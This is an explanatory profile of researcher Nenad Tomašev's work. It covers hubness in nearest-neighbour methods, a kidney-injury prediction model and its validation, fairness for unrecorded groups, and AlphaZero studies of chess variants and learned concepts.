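# Nenad Tomašev: career and research, from high-dimensional data to AI agent economies

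## Career and doctoral research on hubs in high-dimensional data

Nenad Tomašev is a machine-learning researcher and senior staff research scientist at Google DeepMind. Tomašev first worked on methods for high-dimensional data, which have very many measurements per item. Later work covered the prediction of kidney injury in hospital patients, fairness towards people whose group membership is not recorded in the data, what the chess program AlphaZero learned, and proposals for how AI agents might delegate work and trade with one another. Nearly all of this research is joint work.

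Tomašev practised biology "before studying computer science and mathematics", according to Tomašev's web page on Hub Miner, a software library from the doctoral years. The doctorate followed in Ljubljana, Slovenia, at the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory of the Jožef Stefan Institute and the institute's postgraduate school. *The Role Of Hubness in High-dimensional Data Analysis* (Tomašev, 2014) summarises the 2013 dissertation of the same title. Tomašev had left the laboratory by January 2015, when the software release *hubminer* (2015) listed its author's affiliation as "Ex- Artificial Intelligence Laboratory".

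In June 2018 Tomašev recommended on the social network X a paper by "my colleagues at DeepMind", and in July 2019 announced the kidney injury model there. Tomašev was promoted to senior staff research scientist in October 2024. In 2026 Tomašev's X profile still listed that title and gave London as the location.

Dunja Mladenić, of the Ljubljana laboratory, co-wrote much of Tomašev's doctoral research. Miloš Radovanović and Mirjana Ivanović, of the University of Novi Sad in Serbia, had already explained the phenomenon on which the dissertation is based, and they joined Tomašev and Mladenić on some of the papers.

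### Nearest neighbours, and why some points are everyone's neighbour

A trained model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers that a computer has fitted to examples, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote. Most of Tomašev's later work uses neural networks, which are models made of layers of simple calculations joined by adjustable weights. Training changes the weights gradually to improve the network's outputs.

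Tomašev's doctoral work concerns k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) methods, which label a new item by finding the k most similar labelled items and taking a majority vote among them. If k is 5, and three of the five photographs most like a new one show a cat, the method labels the new one "cat". This requires hardly any training, because the program stores the labelled examples and only compares them with a new item when it arrives.

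"Similar" usually means close together in space. Each measurement of an item is one coordinate, so a document described by the counts of 10,000 different words is a point in 10,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions increases, distances between points become more alike, which makes it harder to tell relevant neighbours from irrelevant ones. Researchers call this and related problems the curse of dimensionality.

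Hubness is the tendency of a few points in high-dimensional data, called hubs, to appear on a great many nearest-neighbour lists while most points appear on almost none. It is measured by k-occurrence, the number of other points that have a given point among their k nearest neighbours. Every point has exactly k neighbours, so the average k-occurrence is always k, but the occurrences are distributed more unequally as the number of dimensions grows. *Class Imbalance and The Curse of Minority Hubs* (Tomašev and Mladenić, 2013) sets the threshold for a hub at two standard deviations above the mean.

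Engineers had already encountered hubs in music search, where systems kept returning the same few songs for unrelated queries, and had reported similar problems in speech recognition and fingerprint identification. A 2007 thesis on music retrieval attributed the effect to high dimensionality but did not show how it worked. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) gave a general explanation, showing that hubs arise from the geometry of high-dimensional data rather than from anything particular to songs or fingerprints.

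A small example with five points in four dimensions shows how extra dimensions allow a hub to form. One point is the origin, and each of the other four lies one unit along its own axis. Each of those four is at distance 1 from the origin and √2, or about 1.41, from the other three, so with k = 1 the origin is the nearest neighbour of all four. The four are equally close to the origin, so any one of them can be chosen as its nearest neighbour. The k-occurrences are then 4, 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 1.

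The usual measure of this lopsidedness is skewness, the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation. It is zero for a symmetrical spread and positive when a few values are far above the rest. Here it is about 1.29. The origin falls just short of the formal threshold for a hub, which is 4.1 in this example, but it would be a hub if there were a fifth point on a fifth axis. This cannot happen on a line, because a point there can be the nearest neighbour of at most two others, one on each side.

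The origin in this example is also the point closest to the average of all five, which is the general pattern. Radovanović and colleagues generated 10,000 random points at a time, counted k-occurrences for k = 5 using straight-line distance, and checked how the counts related to each point's distance from the average of the data. They used uniform data, in which every coordinate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and normal data, in which each coordinate follows a bell curve.

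| Dimensions | Skewness, uniform data | Correlation of k-occurrence with distance from the mean, uniform data | Skewness, normal data | Correlation of k-occurrence with distance from the mean, normal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.121 | −0.018 | 0.118 | −0.053 |
| 20 | 1.541 | −0.803 | 2.055 | −0.877 |
| 100 | 5.445 | −0.865 | 19.210 | −0.874 |

In three dimensions, being central is worth nothing. In 20 it almost decides the matter.

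The reason is easiest to see with standard normal data. In d dimensions, a point's distance from the centre averages about √d, but the standard deviation of that distance stays near 0.7 however large d becomes. So in 100 dimensions, most points lie in a thin shell about 10 units from the centre, and a point two standard deviations closer lies at about 8.6. For a point at distance r from the centre, the average squared distance to the other points is r² + d. The typical point is therefore about 14.1 units from the others, and the more central one about 13.2.

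A gap of about one unit is enough to put the central point on many nearest-neighbour lists, because the distances from any one point to the rest have a standard deviation of only about 0.9, and nearest neighbours come from the extreme low end of that range. In three dimensions, with 10,000 points, a point's nearest neighbours are close to it, so a central position does not help a point get onto the list of a point at the edge. Radovanović and colleagues proved that, for normally distributed data, the gap grows with the number of dimensions once that number is large enough.

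The exceptions fit this explanation. Data spread over a surface with no edge, such as a torus, have no centre, and mathematicians had already shown that in many settings neighbour counts there stay even. Normally distributed data also produced no hubs when Radovanović and colleagues compared points by angle alone, ignoring their distance from the centre.

Across 50 real data sets, skewness had a correlation of 0.62 with the number of dimensions and 0.80 with intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent directions the data vary in. For example, a thousand measurements that all rise and fall together have an intrinsic dimension of one. Real data also form clusters, and hubs tend to lie closer to the centres of these clusters than to the centre of the whole data set. Compressing the data to fewer dimensions reduces skewness substantially only when it goes below the intrinsic dimension,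 which discards information.

### Classifiers that use a neighbour's record

A recurring idea in Tomašev's dissertation is that a classifier can keep track of hubs even if it cannot get rid of them. Before it receives any queries, the classifier goes through the labelled data and records how often each point appears on other points' neighbour lists and which classes those other points belong to.

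An appearance is "bad" when the two labels differ, because it would push a kNN vote the wrong way. Radovanović and colleagues had proposed a first correction, which weights each neighbour's vote by e^(−h), where h is the number of standard deviations by which the neighbour's count of bad appearances exceeds the average. A point two standard deviations above average keeps about 14% of a normal vote, but it still votes for its own label, even when nearly all of its appearances are bad.

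In *Hubness-based fuzzy measures for high-dimensional k-nearest neighbor classification*, Tomašev, Radovanović and colleagues based each neighbour's vote on the classes of the points whose nearest-neighbour lists it had appeared on, rather than on its own label. If a point has appeared on 50 lists, 40 of them belonging to points in class B, it contributes 0.8 of a vote to B, whatever its own label is. They called this "a very peculiar property" and reduced the effect by counting each point once as its own neighbour. The method's weakness is that most points in high-dimensional data appear on very few lists. It therefore needs a fallback for points below some minimum count, and they tried four.

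The naive hubness-Bayesian k-nearest neighbour method (NHBNN), which *A probabilistic approach to nearest-neighbor classification* (2011) introduced, uses the same records as evidence in Bayes' rule. Write x₁ to xₖ for the k neighbours of a new point. The probability that the new point belongs to class c is then

P(c | x₁, …, xₖ) ∝ P(c) × P(x₁ | c) × … × P(xₖ | c)

Here P(c) is the share of the data in class c, and P(x₁ | c) is the probability that x₁ is among the k nearest neighbours of a point from class c. Suppose classes A and B each have 500 points, and x₁ is among the k nearest neighbours of 5 points from A and 40 from B. The two probabilities are 0.01 and 0.08, so finding x₁ among a new point's neighbours favours B by eight to one, even if x₁ is labelled A. The program multiplies in the probabilities for the other neighbours and picks the class with the highest result.

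"Naive" refers to the multiplication, which is strictly correct only if neighbours occur independently of one another within each class. They don't, because two points that lie close together tend to appear on the same lists. Tomašev and Mladenić acknowledge that the correlation is high but report that NHBNN still improves on plain kNN. They later extended the method to account for which pairs of neighbours occur together, and in *Hub Co-Occurrence Modeling for Robust High-Dimensional kNN Classification* they tested it on recognising objects in images.

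HIKNN, short for hubness information k-nearest neighbour, starts from a different observation. A point that is on everybody's list tells little about any particular query, whereas a point that almost never appears tells a good deal. Tomasev and Mladenic (2012), in *Nearest Neighbor Voting in High Dimensional Data*, measured this with self-information, the standard measure of how surprising an event is. For a data set of n points it is

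I(x) = log(n / Nₖ(x))

where Nₖ(x) is the k-occurrence of x. Among 1,000 points, a neighbour that occurs 50 times has a self-information of log 20, or about 3.0 using natural logarithms. A neighbour that occurs once has log 1,000, or about 6.9. HIKNN divides both by log n, so the rare neighbour's vote gets a weight of 1 and the hub's vote a weight of about 0.43.

Self-information also determines what each vote contains. If 50 is the highest count in the data, the hub's vote is based entirely on its record, which is long enough to be informative. The neighbour that occurred once votes entirely by its own label, because a record of one appearance is of little use. Neighbours with counts in between use a mixture of record and label. This removes the need for the special fallback that the earlier method used for points without a record.

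Tomašev's summary of the thesis reports statistically significant improvements across many data sets over standard methods that ignore hubness and, for NHBNN, over other variants of kNN. This is good evidence that the corrections improve kNN, but it doesn't establish whether the corrected kNN outperforms quite different kinds of classifiers on the same data.

### Five empty images and the minority hubs

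Tomašev and Mladenić found one result by accident while looking for the best number of dimensions for describing 2,731 images in three categories. As they increased the number of dimensions, the accuracy of kNN with k = 5 kept falling and ended at 21.2%, lower than always guessing the most common category would score.

A file error had given five images an empty description, a string of zeros, and those five had become enormous hubs. A string of zeros is the origin of the space, so the faulty images sat where the hub sits in the four-axis example above. Tomašev and Mladenić, however, attributed the effect more loosely to an interplay between the distance measure and the image descriptions. The five images also belonged to the smallest category, so most of their appearances were bad.

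| Method | Accuracy with the five faulty images |
|---|---|
| kNN, k = 5 | 21.2% |
| kNN with reduced weights for bad hubs | 27.1% |
| Fuzzy voting by record | 59.5% |
| NHBNN | 59.5% |
| HIKNN | 59.6% |

Reducing the weight of the bad hubs' votes barely helped. Methods that based each neighbor's vote on its record did far better. Three different formulas scored within a tenth of a point of one another, so the record itself probably matters more than the formula used. But deleting the five images raised plain kNN's accuracy to around 90%. The record-based methods limited the damage from those images but came nowhere near undoing it, so the case supports finding and inspecting hubs as much as it supports using any of the classifiers.

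Tomašev and Mladenić acknowledge that a file error is a special case and that hubs in practice are usually not faulty points. Their broader finding concerns data in which one class is much larger than another. The usual concern with such data is that majority points fill the neighbourhoods of minority points, so the rare class goes unrecognised. The usual remedy is to give minority examples extra weight.

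In many of the high-dimensional data sets they examined, hubs from the minority class instead caused majority points to be misclassified. In a set of Wikipedia images sorted by whether they show a person, the majority class made up 79.5% of the data but contained only a small portion of the bad hubs. This held for three ways of describing the images.

This is less surprising given the class sizes. If hubs appeared on lists at random in that data set, a majority-class hub would appear on the list of a point from the wrong class about a fifth of the time, and a minority-class hub about four fifths of the time. Hubs don't appear at random, but in high dimensions they do appear on lists across much of the data, and far more of those points are in the wrong class for a minority hub.

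Giving the minority class extra weight then makes matters worse, because it gives more influence to the points that cause the errors. In most of the tests, the hubness-aware methods improved the precision of the minority classes (fewer false alarms) and the recall of the majority class (fewer of its members missed). Tomašev and Mladenić claim only that designers of algorithms had overlooked the pattern, not that it always holds.

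### Hubs as cluster centres

Hubs are central, which causes problems for classifiers but is useful for clustering, the task of sorting unlabelled data into groups. The standard method, K-means, picks K provisional centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the results barely change.

In his dissertation, Tomašev showed that in data of high intrinsic dimension, a point's k-occurrence indicates fairly well how central it is within its cluster. His clustering methods therefore use hubs as cluster centres. The deterministic methods take the strongest hub in each provisional cluster. The random ones choose a point with a probability that depends on its k-occurrence, so the search can recover from a poor early choice. Some versions count k-occurrences within each cluster, and others count them once over the whole data set. According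 to the thesis summary, these were the first clustering methods based on hubness.

Tomašev wrote the software for this research from scratch. Hub Miner is a Java library for running and comparing nearest-neighbour methods on high-dimensional data, with more than 100,000 lines of code by Tomašev's own count. Existing libraries would have been quicker to start with, but Tomašev reports avoiding them to learn the methods in detail, be free to change anything and save computing power, which was scarce. The program calculates the distances between points once, stores them on disk and reuses them in later experiments. Tomašev released the code under an open-source licence (Tomasev, 2014, *Hub Miner*). A companion program, Image Hub Explorer, displays the main hubs in a collection of images, so a person might notice, for example, that five of them are empty.

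### Hubness in current retrieval systems

Few people now classify images with kNN, but nearest-neighbour search is widely used in current AI. A neural network turns a text or picture into an embedding, a list of numbers, often a thousand or more. Items with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system finds the documents whose embeddings are nearest to that of a user's question and passes them to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. If a document's embedding is never among the nearest to any question, the system never passes that document to the model.

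Hubs do appear in these spaces. *GICDM* (2026) reports measurements of them in embeddings from several image networks, using lists of five nearest neighbours. In the mildest case, ImageNet photographs embedded by the network DINOv2, the top 1% of points appeared more than four times as often as the average point, and 10% appeared on no list. Without hubness, the first figure would be slightly above two and the second below 1%. Even this case is clearly lopsided, though far less extreme than the five empty images.

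For text retrieval, *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) warns that hubs may appear in the results of many unrelated queries, much as the songs did. *The Crowded Embedding Space* (2026), which cites work by Radovanović and colleagues and Tomašev's 2013 work, argues that popular topics will push niche ones off the shortlist even if the training data are perfectly balanced. This prediction is based on the geometry of the embedding space, and how much it matters in a given system depends on how strong the hubs are.

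NHBNN and HIKNN can't be applied directly to document search, because they count classes and a document search usually has none. Current remedies for hubs mostly adjust the similarity scores. Centring methods spread the data more evenly around the middle of the space, while scaling methods correct the scores of items that are close to everything. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) reports that scaling works better in searches that match text with images.

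## Kidney injury prediction and fairness for unrecorded groups

At DeepMind, Tomašev worked on predicting which hospital patients would soon develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Doctors usually detect it from a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. Under the international criteria, stage 1 is a rise of 0.3 milligrams per decilitre within 48 hours, or to 1.5 times the patient's usual level within a week. Stage 2 starts at twice the usual level, and stage 3 starts at three times the usual level or when the patient needs dialysis. By the time creatinine rises, the kidneys have often suffered damage that is hard to reverse, so a useful warning has to come before the blood test changes.

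### How the kidney model works

In *A clinically applicable approach to continuous prediction of future acute kidney injury*, Tomašev, Glorot and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network on the records of 703,782 adult patients. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the armed forces, supplied the records after removing identifying details.

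The software divides each patient's history into six-hour blocks, with a fifth block each day for events that have no recorded time. A block can contain blood tests, drugs, procedures and diagnoses, but most of the thousands of possible entries are empty. The first layers of the network therefore compress each block into a much shorter embedding. These layers are trained with the rest of the network, so the compression keeps information that helps predict kidney injury.

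The embedding then goes to a recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of the patient and updates it with every block. If xₜ is the embedding of block t and sₜ is the summary after it, then

sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where training sets the function f. The summary allows the same creatinine reading to mean different things in different patients. A value of 1.2 is a warning in someone who had 0.8 all week and a good sign in someone who had 2.0 yesterday.

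At each step, the network uses the summary to estimate the probability of kidney injury within the next 48 hours. It also forecasts several blood test results. Tomašev told Fortune (2019) that these forecasts can help doctors see why the model flags a patient as at risk.

The last step is to calibrate the model's probabilities, so that when it gives a risk of 20%, injury follows about 20% of the time. Raw network outputs are often poorly calibrated. Tomašev and colleagues corrected them with isotonic regression, which replaces each raw score with the frequency of injury observed at similar scores, without assigning a lower risk to a higher score. The system raises an alert when the corrected risk passes a chosen threshold.

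### What the results count

Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of real cases that a model detects. Precision is the share of its alerts that are correct. Lowering the alert threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision. At the setting that Tomašev and colleagues highlighted, the model predicted 55.8% of all episodes of kidney injury in hospital, and 90.2% of those that later required dialysis, up to 48 hours ahead. It produced two false alerts for every true one, a precision of about 33%.

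The recall figures are based on episodes of injury, while the precision figure is based on alerts. An episode counts as caught if the model raised at least one correct alert beforehand, but because the model runs every six hours, one episode can produce several alerts. Out of 100 episodes, the model would catch about 56. With two false alerts for every true one, there would be 112 false alerts if each caught episode produced one true alert, and 448 if each produced four. The headline figures are therefore not enough to work out how many alerts hospital staff would have to deal with.

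Joseph Vassalotti, a kidney specialist, told Scientific American that the algorithm needed more work to reduce false positives. Dominic King of DeepMind replied that about half of them were not a real concern, because they came either more than 48 hours before an injury or shortly after one. The paper supports this figure, reporting that 49% of the false alerts occurred during hospital stays that included an episode of kidney injury. An early alert may still help, but one that arrives after the injury gives no advance warning and still takes up someone's time.

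The paper has 27 authors. Its contributions statement credits Tomašev with a part in every listed task except clinical expertise and project management. Tomašev helped to start the project, build the data set, write the software, design the network, run the calibration and error analyses, and write the paper.

### A test in women

About 94% of the veterans were men. The original paper reported that the model worked less well for women, predicting 44.8% of their episodes compared with 56.0% of men's. *Development and Validation of Transportable, Clinically Applicable and Scalable Machine Learning Models* (Cao, 2024) describes a fuller test that a University of Michigan team first published in 2022.

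DeepMind had not released its model, so the team rebuilt key parts of it using records from 278,813 veterans. The VA's computing platform lacked the graphics processors needed to train a recurrent network efficiently, so the team used gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that adds small sets of yes-or-no rules, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. DeepMind had tested this method and found it slightly weaker than the network. The team then applied the rebuilt model to 165,359 stays at Michigan's own hospital, where half the patients were women.

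The results are given as the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case that leads to injury than to one that does not. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing. For kidney injury of any stage, the rebuilt model scored 82.0% on veterans, against 88.9% for DeepMind's version of the same method. The rebuilt model had fewer than half as many inputs as DeepMind's and no billing codes. It is a weaker copy, and its results are better evidence about training on VA data than about DeepMind's network.

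For injury of any stage, the gap between the sexes was small among veterans and absent at Michigan. It was much larger for stage 3 and above:

| Patients tested | Training data | AUC, women | AUC, men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans | VA only | 71.1% | 83.9% |
| Veterans | VA, then Michigan | 69.1% | 82.8% |
| Michigan | VA only | 76.3% | 82.7% |
| Michigan | VA, then Michigan | 85.5% | 88.6% |

Calibration was also worse for women. Among veterans, the model overestimated women's risk of injury of any stage. At Michigan, it overestimated everyone's risk at every stage, and women's more than men's.

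The second and fourth rows show the results after the team continued the training on a fifth of the Michigan data, adding ten rounds of trees to the original 160. This improved calibration at Michigan, raised scores for both sexes and halved the gap between them. It did not help among veterans, where Cao describes the gap as worse, although it grew by only about one percentage point. Only 94 women in the whole VA data set reached stage 3, and the test portion was a fifth of the total, so the women's score probably depends on about 19 patients.

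The team also selected Michigan women who resembled the female veterans on average in age, race, kidney disease and heart failure. The model still performed about as well on them as on other Michigan women. Cao therefore suspects that differences in how VA hospitals treat women matter more than differences between the patients. This is plausible, but matching the groups on four averages leaves many other differences between them. It is safer to conclude that adding data from women elsewhere repaired the model for the hospital that supplied the data, and that other hospitals can't assume the repair will carry over to their own patients.

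### Clinical use and newer models

DeepMind announced the kidney model on the same day as an evaluation of Streams, its phone app for hospital staff, and the two are easy to confuse. Suleyman and King (2019) state in *Using AI to give doctors a 48-hour head start on life-threatening illness* that Streams used no AI and detected kidney injury with the health service's existing formula. They intended to add predictive models later. At the Royal Free hospital trust in London, the share of kidney injury cases that staff missed fell from 12.4% to 3.3% with the app. The trade publication DOTmed reported that the VA planned a clinical trial of the kidney model in Palo Alto, California, but according to Cao the VA has not put the model into use.

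Newer models also perform worse at hospitals where they weren't trained. In *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the South Korean company AITRICS, trained three kinds of neural network at one South Korean hospital and tested them at another and on intensive care records from Boston. When predicting 48 hours ahead, the networks had AUCs of 91% to 95% at the hospital where they were trained, 76% to 82% at the second Korean hospital and 85% to 90% in Boston. The best of the three gave almost three false alerts for every true one at the second hospital and more than six in Boston.

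Lee and colleagues also simulated running the models every 12 hours, as a hospital would. The network with the highest AUC in the original tests flagged more than 98% of the patients who never developed kidney injury, at an alert threshold of 50%. Another network, with a lower AUC, flagged 7% to 8% of them. A hospital that chose by AUC alone would have picked the first network. Recalibrating with each hospital's own data made the probabilities far more accurate.

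All of these tests used old records, so they can show whether an alert would have come in time, but not whether doctors would have acted on it or whether patients would have benefited.

*Use of deep learning to develop continuous-risk models for adverse event prediction* (Tomašev, Baur and colleagues, 2021) turned the kidney project's method into a general procedure for predicting other kinds of harm. Tomašev later joined the Google team behind Med-PaLM, a language model that answers medical questions.

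### When the data do not record the group

Cao's team could measure the gap between women and men because hospital records include each patient's sex, but the records seldom include sexual orientation or gender identity. In *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics*, Tomasev, McKee and colleagues (2021) examined what this means for queer people, a term they use for anyone whose sexual identity, gender identity or sexual characteristics differ from the norm. Their two co-authors, Jackie Kay and Shakir Mohamed, had also worked on the kidney model.

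The paper gives three reasons why data on these groups are missing. Sometimes nobody thought to ask. In other cases, asking is illegal or answering would be dangerous. Some identities also change over time and between social settings, so no fixed label would be correct.

The two most common approaches to algorithmic fairness both assume that somebody knows which group each person belongs to. Parity tests compare a model's results between groups, for example by checking that error rates are equal. The other approach removes the protected characteristic from the data so that the model can't use it. If nobody recorded the characteristic, parity tests are impossible and there is nothing to remove, but the model can still pick it up indirectly. For example, human graders have given lower scores to CVs that mention queer organisations or activities than to the same CVs without them. A model trained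 on those scores can learn the same bias even if the data has no column for sexual orientation.

A small calculation shows how much an average can hide. Suppose a model assesses 10,000 people, and 500 of them (5%) belong to an unrecorded group. The model is wrong about 30% of that group and 10% of everyone else:

0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 10% = 1.5% + 9.5% = 11%

The developer sees an error rate of 11%, close to the 10% that most people experience. If the rate for the small group rose to 40%, the overall rate would rise only to 11.5%, a change that could easily be mistaken for random variation. Collecting more data of the same kind would make the estimate of the average more precise but would not reveal the gap between the groups.

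### Privacy and content moderation

The paper surveys privacy, censorship, language, online safety, health and employment. Trying to fill in the missing data is most dangerous in the area of privacy. In 2017 researchers at Stanford University trained a model on 35,326 photographs of faces to guess people's sexual orientation and reported high accuracy. Critics later found serious flaws in the method. Tomašev and colleagues accept the criticism but argue that the danger remains, because records of what people read, like and click could eventually allow accurate guesses. In some countries where homosexuality is a crime, the authorities already use dating apps to find and entrap people.

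Medical researchers have built programs that search doctors' notes for signs that a patient is gay or transgender, to check whether such patients receive good care. Despite this good intention, the programs still pose a risk because they may identify patients who never told their doctor. The paper also discusses filters that alter photographs or recordings before people post them, so that software can't extract sensitive information. It describes these filters as somewhat promising but says they need more work to be reliable.

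Content moderation software can harm the people it is supposed to protect. Queer people receive a great deal of abuse online, and no team of human moderators could read every post. But one study found that an existing system for detecting toxic language routinely judged drag queens' posts to be as offensive as those of white supremacists. The system also associated the words "gay", "queer" and "lesbian" with high toxicity. It did not take into account that drag queens often use mock insults among friends, which can help people cope with real hostility.

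The opposite error, failing to detect abuse, is harder to fix. Calling a transgender person by a former name can be a serious form of abuse, but the words themselves look harmless. To recognise the abuse, a moderation system needs the former name, which the person may want to keep private.

Developers can test for part of the first problem without knowing anybody's identity, by adding the word "gay" to a harmless sentence and checking whether the toxicity score rises. No similar test exists for a hospital model, because the relevant trait belongs to the patient and doesn't appear as a word in the input.

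### Remedies and their cost

The paper discusses several ways to protect groups whose membership isn't recorded. The most direct is to use proxies, which are recorded facts that often correlate with the missing one, as postcode can with race. But a proxy for sexual orientation would probably rely on stereotypes, and a reliable one could also be used to expose people.

Individual fairness avoids groups by requiring a model to treat similar people similarly. In its standard form, the difference between two people's results can't exceed the distance between them on an agreed measure of similarity. This measure is difficult to design because it can't include the unrecorded trait. Tomašev and colleagues expect that it would need many proxy features instead, which again means collecting a lot of personal data.

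A third approach trains the model to do as well as possible for the worst-off group, whichever group that turns out to be. It needs no labels and in principle also covers religion, disability and class. The paper describes it as well suited to unrecorded traits.

In the earlier example, the model makes 1,100 errors, so someone could pick 500 of the people it got wrong and call them a group with an error rate of 100%. Protecting every possible group of that size would mean trying to correct individual errors, many of which may be random. Some methods therefore consider only groups that a program can identify from the recorded data. This makes the task manageable, but it can miss a group whose members have little in common in those data.

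In *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), Andrus and Villeneuve, who both worked at the non-profit Partnership on AI, argued that collecting the missing data openly also has drawbacks. Asking people directly usually gives the most accurate labels, but many won't answer. Inferring the labels covers everyone but produces more mistakes, and people lose control over how others classify them. Organisations may also use data from a fairness check for other purposes. When users of the dating app Grindr learned that it had shared their HIV status with analytics companies, far fewer of them disclosed it on the app.

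Andrus and Villeneuve do not oppose all collection of such data. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many US states and local authorities left race out of their records, which hid how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino communities were. Andrus and Villeneuve recommend involving the affected communities in decisions about what to collect, and using small surveys and interviews where a large database would be risky. They cite the 2021 paper in support of working with queer people to find out where a system fails them, rather than trying to label them more accurately.

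This objection applies most strongly to proxies and least to worst-case training, which doesn't label anyone. Without labels, however, nobody can confirm that worst-case training has lowered the error rate for the hidden 5% from 30%. A small study with volunteers who state their identity could provide some evidence. Tomasev and colleagues warn that such volunteers may represent only part of the community, so the estimate would be uncertain and possibly biased.

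Work of this kind depends on cooperation between AI researchers and organisations that know the people affected. In 2020 Tomašev, Mohamed and others published guidelines for such "AI for social good" partnerships in *Nature Communications*. In one such partnership, Troll Patrol, Amnesty International and the Canadian company Element AI combined crowdsourced judgements with language-processing software to measure abuse of women journalists and politicians on Twitter.

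## Chess and mathematics: what people can learn from trained networks

Tomašev's chess research uses AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns a board game by playing against itself, given only the rules. *Computers and chess masters* recounts that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proposed that a chess computer search exhaustively through possible moves. For decades, the strongest programs combined huge searches with scoring rules written by people. AlphaZero scores positions with a neural network instead. For any position, the network gives a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A search uses these outputs to explore the most promising continuations, 800 times per move during training, and the program usually plays the move it explored most. Because the search looks ahead, it tends to find better moves than the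 network does alone. Training adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the results of the games. The improved network then produces better games to train on, and the cycle repeats.

### Nine altered versions of chess

Top-level chess has many draws, and players memorise long opening sequences at home with computers. Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, proposed abolishing castling, the move that takes the king towards a corner and brings out a rook. Strong players would normally have to play such a game for years before anyone knew what it was like. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Ulrich Paquet, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Kramnik used self-play to get an early answer. Tomašev and Paquet contributed equally.

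They tested nine rule changes separately, training AlphaZero from scratch for each one with the same settings and a million training steps. Each trained program then played 10,000 games against itself at about one second per move and 1,000 at about one minute per move. The program chose the first 20 moves (ten by each side) partly at random, favouring those its search had explored most, so that the games would not all be nearly the same.

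White's score counts a win as 1 and a draw as ½:

| Version | Rule change | White's score, 1 second per move | White's score, 1 minute per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | None | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| No castling | Nobody may castle | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| Torpedo | Pawns may advance two squares from anywhere | 56.8% | 54.0% |
| Stalemate = win | Leaving the opponent without a legal move wins | 53.0% | 51.1% |
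| Pawn-back | Pawns may also step back one square | 51.1% | 50.1% |

White's average score per game counts a win as 1, a draw as half and a loss as 0, so White's share of wins minus Black's is twice that score minus 1. At one minute per move, White won 1.6 more games per hundred than Black in classical chess, 2.6 more without castling and 8 more in Torpedo. At that speed, White's scores in classical and no-castling chess differ by five points over 1,000 games, which could be chance. At one second per move, they differ by 150 points over 10,000 games, which is much stronger evidence of a real difference.

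Draws became more common with longer thinking time in every version. At both thinking times, the four versions with the fewest draws were Torpedo, a milder form of Torpedo, no castling, and stalemate as a win. Those four also gave White the largest advantage. Pawn-back and a version in which pawns never move two squares had the most draws. Kramnik studied the longer games and concluded that the stalemate rule would make little difference at the top level, because the weaker side can almost always draw without relying on stalemate.

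The rule changes also altered what the pieces were worth. Tomašev and colleagues fitted a simple formula that predicts a game's result from the difference between the two sides' counts of each piece. By this formula, a knight is worth 3.05 pawns in classical chess, close to the textbook value of 3, but 2.25 in Torpedo and 1.8 when pawns can also move sideways. Pawns are more valuable when they are more mobile, so every other piece is worth fewer pawns.

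Variants with fewer draws tended to have less varied openings. Tomašev and colleagues used the network's move probabilities to estimate the number of plausible sequences for the first 20 moves. Classical chess had about 2.6 trillion, compared with about 1 trillion without castling and over 80,000 trillion in the slow version with one-square pawn moves.

In these games both sides used the same network, so they had the same knowledge and blind spots. The results are good evidence of how the rule sets compare when two equal, very strong players use them. They don't show how often people would draw, because people get tired, prepare for particular opponents and differ in strength. Tomašev and colleagues call the figures a preliminary guess about human play, based on the assumption that people struggle with the same positions as AlphaZero.

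In the first no-castling tournament, held in Chennai in January 2020, 89% of games had a winner. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the players had very little time per game and no established openings to follow. Kramnik expected more decisive games only "until the new theory develops".

### Looking for human concepts inside the network

A second project examined the network itself. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested whether AlphaZero had developed recognisably human ideas about chess without ever seeing a human game. The co-authors included Tomašev, Paquet, Kramnik and Been Kim of Google Brain.

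Each of the network's 20 main layers turns a position into 16,384 numbers. A probe is a small separate model that tries to predict a human concept from those numbers. One such concept is mobility, a score for how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's. If z is the list of numbers from a layer, the probe calculates

g(z) = w · z + b

where training chooses the weights w and the constant b to bring g(z) as close as possible to the true mobility score. McGrath and colleagues trained such probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. They kept the probe simple on purpose. A more powerful one might work out mobility for itself from the positions of the pieces, which would reveal nothing about the network. They also ran probes on the raw board and on an untrained network for comparison.

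They probed every layer of the network at many stages of training for concepts taken from the chess program Stockfish and for 116 concepts of their own. Many concepts became much easier to detect after about 32,000 of the million training steps. By 64,000 steps, a probe on the tenth layer accounted for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score for a position.

Material, the total value of each side's pieces, began to predict the network's evaluations at about 16,000 training steps. King safety and mobility did so from about 32,000 steps. Standard opening moves became common between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, once the network had learned approximate piece values.

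Kramnik reached a similar conclusion without seeing these measurements. He reviewed 100 games between the versions from 16,000 and 32,000 steps and noticed that the earlier one misjudged material. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, he saw improvement mainly in king safety.

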